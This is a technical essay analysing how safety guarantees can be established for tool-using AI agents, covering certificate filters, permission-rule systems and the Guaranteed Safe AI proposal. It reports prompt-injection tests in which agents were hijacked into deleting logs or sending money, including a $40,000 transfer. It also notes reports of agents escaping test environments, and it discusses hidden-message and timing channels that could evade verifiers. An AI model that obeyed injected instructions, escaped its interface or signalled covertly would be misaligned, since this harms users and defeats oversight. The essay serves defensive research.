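The first filter assigned a probability of zero to hazards that had never occurred in the logs, so it permitted calls that could cause them. Baheri and Wei's filter treated unseen calls as completely uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm, so the logs didn't need to contain any accidents.

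In this test, the certified risk of zero comes from the structural prior, the engineers' lists of possible outcomes, which exclude every route to harm through the remaining calls. The logged frequencies could not establish it, because even with 4,000 samples per pair, the program would have to allow a probability of roughly 3% for any harmful outcome on a list.

Baheri and Wei then applied the same filter to seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small open Qwen2.5 models at two randomness settings each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file contained a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack the agent. The instruction was to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero for the scripted agent to 84.7% for the worst controller. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

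With no filter and its randomness set to zero, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter blocked the deletion every time, and the model's success rate on its real task stayed at 55.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised success from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to change permissions too early, and after the filter blocked this, it requested the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted it, so it was safe but never finished the task.

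### What zero failures can show

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The bound is 2% for one controller's 150 episodes and 0.29% for all 1,050 episodes together. The 0.29% bound applies only to the average over the seven controllers, one of which was never unsafe even without the filter. For the 39 attacked episodes of a single model, the bound is 7.4%.

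A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could have up to 29 harmful outcomes a day and still be within the 0.29% bound. To show by testing alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the attacks in these trials all had the same goal. The certificate doesn't have this limitation because it covers the worst permitted behavior, but it depends on assumptions that testing doesn't require.

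### When the abstraction is wrong

The Markov property is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose the hidden part of the transcript can shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of η, measured in the same way as β. Baheri and Wei prove that the bound then loosens by at most Tη/2, which is 5η for a task of ten calls. An η of 0.01, which corresponds to moving half a percentage point of probability, would use up an entire risk budget of 5%. The engineer would have to be sure that η is well below this value.

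This is hard to establish from logs. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state in the file system depended on the previous state as well as the current one, and found no significant effect. The largest difference they measured was 0.08, which would add 40 percentage points to the bound if it were real. But when they shuffled the data to remove any real dependence, differences of up to about 0.20 still appeared by chance, so the test is far too coarse to detect an η of 0.01. It did detect a serious defect: when they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of the seven pairs they could test showed dependence. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

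Adding predicates makes the Markov property more plausible but requires much more data. Twenty predicates give about a million abstract states, which with ten types of call make about 10 million pairs. Collecting 1,000 samples for each pair would take at least 10 billion logged calls. The radius would grow only from 0.14 to 0.21, because R appears inside a logarithm, so the difficulty is collecting samples for every pair. Many of the pairs would never occur, but the filter must block any unfamiliar call that might lead to harm, so an agent in a varied environment could spend much of its time waiting for a human.

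If a predicate or a possible outcome is left out, the bound can be invalid, and the error won't be visible in the calculation. For example, if a test system and a production system share a storage volume and no predicate records this, deleting the volume from the test system looks harmless. In the PocketOS case, the backups disappeared along with the database. An engineer who had listed only "database deleted, backups intact" as the result of the call could have certified the deletion as recoverable.

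The certificate also becomes invalid when the environment changes, for instance when a provider updates its interface or an administrator grants the agent new permissions. It is designed to remain valid after only one kind of change, the replacement of the language model.

### Predicting what one agent will do next

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent's situation with predicates and learns transition probabilities from logs, but it models the agent and its environment together. It estimates the probability that the current agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. For example, a household agent may be about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. If the estimated probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

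In tests on a household agent running GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94% but lowered task completion further. A probabilistic model of the agent's behavior can permit a risky call that the agent rarely makes, so it may restrict a well-behaved agent less than a worst-case filter does. But its probabilities may be wrong if the owner switches to a different language model.

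Statistical certification is also impractical in some of its applications. The number of samples the theory requires can depend on how much small errors in the transition probabilities add up over time. In autonomous driving, where the abstract state usually stays the same from one moment to the next, this factor alone raises the requirement more than 10¹⁴-fold. The researchers switched to a less demanding guarantee there, but their 30 recorded runs per scenario were still far too few for it. They present the driving experiments as a test of early warning, not as certification.

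### Permission rules that need no probabilities

The developers of most tool-using agents write rules about which calls may run, instead of giving the agent a learned model of risk. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule triggered by every bank transfer can require the user's approval if the recipient isn't a family member. *Agentao* (2026) describes a layered version that applies fixed safety checks before any user-written rules, and allows a call, denies it or prompts the user.

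*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages only to alice". A program checks each call against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. Because each task needs different permissions, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and updates it as the agent works. A solver compares each update with the current policy. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and all others require approval. A prompt injection that fools the policy-writing model therefore cannot add permissions without approval.

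A rule of this kind holds in every run. If the policy forbids emails to outside addresses, the email tool will not send one, regardless of the language model, the task length or the attacker's wording. This guarantee requires no logs, Markov property or confidence level, but every call must pass through the check, and the rule must describe the harmful calls correctly. The guarantee concerns which calls run, while Baheri and Wei's certificate bounds the probability that permitted calls lead to harm.

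Rules have worked well on benchmarks. AgentSpec's hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every request for more permissions was approved automatically. The rate was zero when a human reviewed the policies. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with policies written by a model and to zero with hand-written rules.

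In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) take rules from an organization's written policy instead of the user's request. A language model translates each sentence of the policy into a rule once, before deployment. They compared several defenses on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same open model as the agent throughout.

| Defense | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
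| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, policies written by the model | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures occurred on requests like "pay the bill, like last month". Such a request doesn't name an account, so a policy based on it could not specify the recipient, and the attacker's account number passed. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. It blocked payments to the attackers, but also payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself.

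Blocking calls can also help an agent complete its tasks. On a customer-service benchmark with airline policies, 66.3% of the changes made by an unprotected agent violated the policy, compared with 2.6% with the NOMOS gate. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from hand-written checks, explaining that a forbidden change can silently corrupt a record and leave the agent unable to complete the task correctly.

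### Faulty rules and harmful calls that obey them

The main weakness of rules is that somebody has to write them correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's deterministic guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete manual policies, which are easy to get wrong. Letting a language model write the rules does not solve the problem. In one of AgentSpec's tests, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model missed 29% of the hazards, although 96% of the cases they flagged were hazardous.

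Yu and colleagues found that 37% of 79 candidate rules translated for the airline had a structural fault that a simple program could find. In a retail policy, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication.

Other faults appear only in use. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake when they replayed old transcripts and saw that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. In a different test, on tasks in the messaging program Slack, one rule never took effect. Correcting it stopped all the attacks that had been getting through, but the share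 of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Even a correct rule permits harm the policy's author did not foresee. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent responded to a malicious instruction by sending money to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed this, and the benchmark did not count it as a successful attack because the attacker received nothing. With Llama-3.3-70B, it happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one of those runs, the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent $40,000 in four payments. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system, also warns that determinism does not guarantee correctness.

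In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a check before each tool call can enforce. If the check must stop every violation without ever interfering with compliant behavior, it can enforce only policies whose violations become certain at some call. A daily spending cap qualifies, because the check can add up past transfers and refuse the one that would exceed the cap. So does "send nothing after the user revokes access". The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because a confirmation may still follow when the agent proposes a payment, so blocking the payment could be wrong. Once the payment has gone through, the check can't undo it. A developer can instead enforce a different policy that requires confirmation before payment.

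Some policies also depend on facts that no simple program can check. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address", a system must decide whether a message contains personal data, and in practice it uses a classifier that makes mistakes. The guarantee then becomes statistical again, with a trade-off between missed violations and blocked legitimate emails. Ray shows that it may not be possible to measure this trade-off from logs collected without a filter, because agents change their behavior after a refusal, as the 3-billion-parameter model did when it went back for confirmation. Baheri and Wei's bound covers every way an agent could react, but it requires predicates that a program can evaluate without error.

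## What a guarantee about open-ended agent behavior would have to assume

The braking distance v²/(2a) is an unusually good structural prior. An engineer can write it down before the car moves and measure the deceleration a on a test track. It describes the car rather than the driver, so it holds for a novice, a racing driver or someone trying to crash. It uses only two state variables, however complicated the driver's plans are.

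Five beliefs might play the same role for an agent with broad abilities, such as one that writes code, sends email and spends money:

- Safety varies smoothly in an embedding space.
- Mixtures of safe policies are safe.
- A barrier in a latent space separates safe situations from unsafe ones.
- A short list covers the irreversible outcomes.
- The agent can act only through a restricted interface.

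The braking distance example suggests four tests for each belief. Can a designer state it before seeing data? Can anyone check it? Does it still hold against an adversary or for a more capable model? Does the work it requires grow with the range of the agent's behavior, or only with the size of its interface? For an open-ended agent, the failure set contains outcomes such as a deleted database, and the safe set contains the situations from which the agent can still avoid them.

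### Beliefs about the agent's behavior

An embedding is a vector that a neural network assigns to a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A designer could assume that a command's safety margin changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance, and certify commands close to known safe ones, as LoSBO does with controller settings. But similar commands can have very different effects. Suppose a command that deletes a scratch folder has a margin of 1, but changing one character makes it delete customer records, with a margin of −1. If the two embeddings are 0.01 apart, L is at least 200, so the designer can use the scratch-folder command to certify only commands within 0.005 of it.

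We can't derive the Lipschitz constant L from physical laws, and comparing sampled commands gives only a lower bound on it. An attacker can search for the places where safety changes fastest. A new embedding model requires a new L, and the number of samples needed to cover the embedding space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Treating the convex hull of safe demonstrations as safe assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features. For an agent, the features might be money spent, files deleted and messages sent. Nobody can check that the list includes everything that matters, and a capable model could do damage that none of the features record. Averages from ordinary use also don't show how the agent behaves under a prompt injection.

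An agent can't safely mix steps from different routines, just as it can't safely mix the two policies that steer around a tree. If one routine copies data from server A to server B and then wipes A, and another copies from B to A and then wipes B, an agent that takes only the wiping step from each loses both copies.

Pandya and colleagues define the ideal safe set for a latent space. A latent state z encodes what the agent has read and done, and a decoder translates z into a state of the world. The safe set contains every z from which some policy keeps the decoded state out of the failure set forever. This definition depends on a correct decoder. An agent that reads "backup complete" may have the same latent state whether the backup is on a separate system or on the volume the agent is about to delete. If the decoder returns a single guess, the deletion could count as safe even if it would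 destroy the backup. They also mention a stricter version, in which the decoder returns every world state compatible with z and none of them may be a failure. The agent would then have to find out where the backup was before deleting the volume.

In practice, designers learn latent barriers from samples, and adaptive attacks still succeeded against BarrierSteer about half the time on one model. ReGuard runs as a separate model, so an owner can replace the agent without retraining ReGuard. However, a more capable agent may reach situations that ReGuard's simulator never produced.

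### Beliefs about what the agent can change

A designer can list certain irreversible outcomes in advance, such as a completed payment or the loss of data that has no backup. The list describes the environment, so it does not depend on the agent's wording or abilities. A program can often check whether a listed outcome has occurred, but not whether the list is complete.

In Baheri and Wei's method, an engineer can guard against omissions by listing more possible outcomes for each call, but a longer list makes the filter stricter. In the earlier example with 1,000 logged uses of each call, listing 20 possible outcomes instead of 4 raises the radius β from 0.14 to 0.21. If one of the added outcomes is harmful, the worst-case calculation gives it a probability of about 10% per use, even if it has never happened. If the engineer lists every conceivable harmful outcome, the filter will forbid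 almost everything.

A restricted interface is the closest equivalent to the braking distance. The designer writes down the permitted calls, engineers can inspect or formally verify the software that enforces them, and the limits apply to any model. The effort required grows with the number of call types and predicates, not with the variety of the agent's plans.

This advantage disappears if a call accepts free text. A thermostat with 20 settings allows 20 actions, but an email tool that accepts 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10⁴⁰⁰ messages. An agent that cannot delete a database could email an administrator a convincing reason to delete it. Baheri and Wei assume that the environment treats every model alike, which is reasonable for a file system. But a person's response depends on how persuasive the message is, so the call type would have to record persuasiveness for the assumption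 to hold.

| Belief | Can a designer state it in advance? | Can anyone check it? | Does it survive an attacker or stronger model? | What its cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness in an embedding space | Only by guessing L | No, samples underestimate L | No | Dimension of the embedding |
| Convexity of safe policies | Yes, given the features | The arithmetic, but not the choice of features | No | Number of features |
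| Barrier in a latent space | Only with a learned decoder | Only at sampled points | Not reliably | Dimension of the latent space |
| List of irreversible outcomes | Yes | Each item, but not completeness | Yes, for listed outcomes | Number of listed facts |
| Restricted interface | Yes | Largely, by verifying software | Yes, while the agent stays inside it | Number of call types and facts |

### When an agent leaves its interface

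Suppose a certificate limits the risk of harm through the permitted calls to ε per task, and the agent finds a route outside those calls with probability q. The total risk can be as high as ε + q. With ε = 0.1% and q = 2%, this upper bound is 2.1%. Collecting enough logs to reduce ε to 0.01% would only lower it to 2.01%.

Recent incidents show that q is not always negligible. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A test environment is a restricted interface, so every escape from one means that somebody was wrong about what the agent could do. The PocketOS deletion shows that an incomplete list of outcomes can do similar harm.

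A more capable model may also find routes that its predecessor missed, so an estimate of q from the old model does not carry over to the new one.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious case for guarantees about advanced AI. Its proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

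The AI can remain an uninterpretable neural network. In one version, it submits each solution with a proof, and a program called a gatekeeper releases the solution only if the proof is valid. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, even if finding it is very hard.

Reachability analysis has the same three parts in a failure set, a model of motion and a calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

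| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest or nearly strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A verified abstraction of physical laws |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated searches for failures | A proven bound on the probability of failure |

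A rule against emailing outside addresses is an intermediate specification on this scale.

They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them.

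The world model does not have to make exact predictions. Nora Ammann, a co-author, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*: a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the actual temperature. Similarly, a world model could allow for a wide range of human behavior, and the specification would have to hold for all of it. Robust barriers treat wind this way, and the same difficulty arises if the range is too wide. If the model allows an employee to do anything after reading an email, the verifier can't certify any email as safe.

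### Harms that nobody can specify

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as an AI's setting becomes more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once an AI optimizes for it. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) adds that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

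The proponents reply that a specification can define safety for a whole system without defining every concept inside it. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not collide with anything, even though they can't specify correct recognition of every object. Ammann also suggests using narrow AI systems to find gaps in a specification by generating surprising examples that the specification would permit.

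Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticized the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "vaporware" in a response to Ammann's post. Hatfield-Dodds thinks its advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

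Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide area, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage any AI could do. This is a good reason to build such systems, but it does not guarantee the behavior of an agent that writes emails and negotiates with people.

### World models that nobody can validate

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only bugs in the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

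Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies that a safety check can be much cruder than a prediction. It could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds considers biological modeling of this kind far beyond the state of the art. Dickson also mentions that harm could come from inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool, which a check on viral entry would miss.

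Steve Omohundro, another co-author, avoids the biology by having a safety board approve a list of DNA sequences and making the synthesis machine refuse all others. The prior then describes a restricted interface, and engineers can verify this prior from the machine's design without modeling a human body. However, a researcher who needs a new sequence has to wait for the board, and the proof does not cover the board's judgment.

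Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated plans against humanity, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a verifier's model has to cover the effects of every output it might approve, not just the one plan that an attacker's model has to get right.

Dickson describes the proponents as hoping for a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the goal is a measurable bound rather than perfection. The bound can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 5,000 steps, this lower bound is only 61%. Raising it to 99% would require justifying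 an ε of about 0.000002.

The proponents would therefore monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup controller if observations contradict the world model. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next two time steps, which makes the proof much easier. This requires a backup that works, and for a fast car, halting the agent isn't enough. A monitor may also detect an error in the model only after an irreversible action, such as a payment, has gone through.

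### Effects outside the model

A proof about software can fail because of the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying sensors, processors and memory as well, starting with simple parts and combining them into larger systems.

The AI's answers can also carry hidden messages or influence the people who read them. To address this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that each answer is correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it communicates at most one bit of its own choosing. This could work for some mathematical problems, but most programs, plans and emails have many acceptable versions.

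Even at one bit per task, an AI could send a million bits over a million tasks, enough to encode about 20,000 words of ordinary text. A commenter on Ammann's post also pointed out that an AI could send information by varying how quickly it answers, which a proof about the answer would not cover.

### Progress since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. The program originally aimed to demonstrate frontier AI in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple wrote that ARIA had canceled plans to fund specialized AI for the work because he expected rapidly improving frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

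In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the program's new director, Ammann, reports that the program moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. The plan also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. Cybersecurity is now the program's first area of application.

Verifiers have advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Software suits formal verification because code is already a formal object, so nobody has to model a patient or an employee.

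Such proofs could lower q by making restricted interfaces harder to escape, but they do not determine which emails are harmful. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise stresses that a proof's value depends on how well the formal model matches the deployed system.

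### How small risks add up

Baheri and Wei's certificate applies to one task with a limited number of calls. A certified risk of 1% per task permits up to 10,000 expected failures in a million tasks, whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add. If they are not independent, thousands could happen at once, for example after an attacker discovers a prompt injection that works on every copy of the agent.

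The actual risk may be far below the certified risk, but certifying a lower risk from logs takes much more data. The table applies Baheri and Wei's formula to a task with a single risky call that has never caused harm in the logs. The settings are the same as in the earlier example: four possible outcomes, 100 state-call pairs, and 95% confidence.

| Certified risk per task | Most failures to expect in a million tasks | Harmless logged uses needed |
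|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 5.1 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row corresponds to a less than 1% chance of any failure across a million tasks. Collecting the data for it would take about 140,000 years at a billion logged uses a day.

A designer who needs that level of safety has to make the outcome impossible, for instance by keeping backups on a system that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The risk of losing the backups through the agent's permitted calls is then zero in every task, so it doesn't accumulate. But if the designer is wrong about what the credentials can reach, the backups are exposed in all million tasks.
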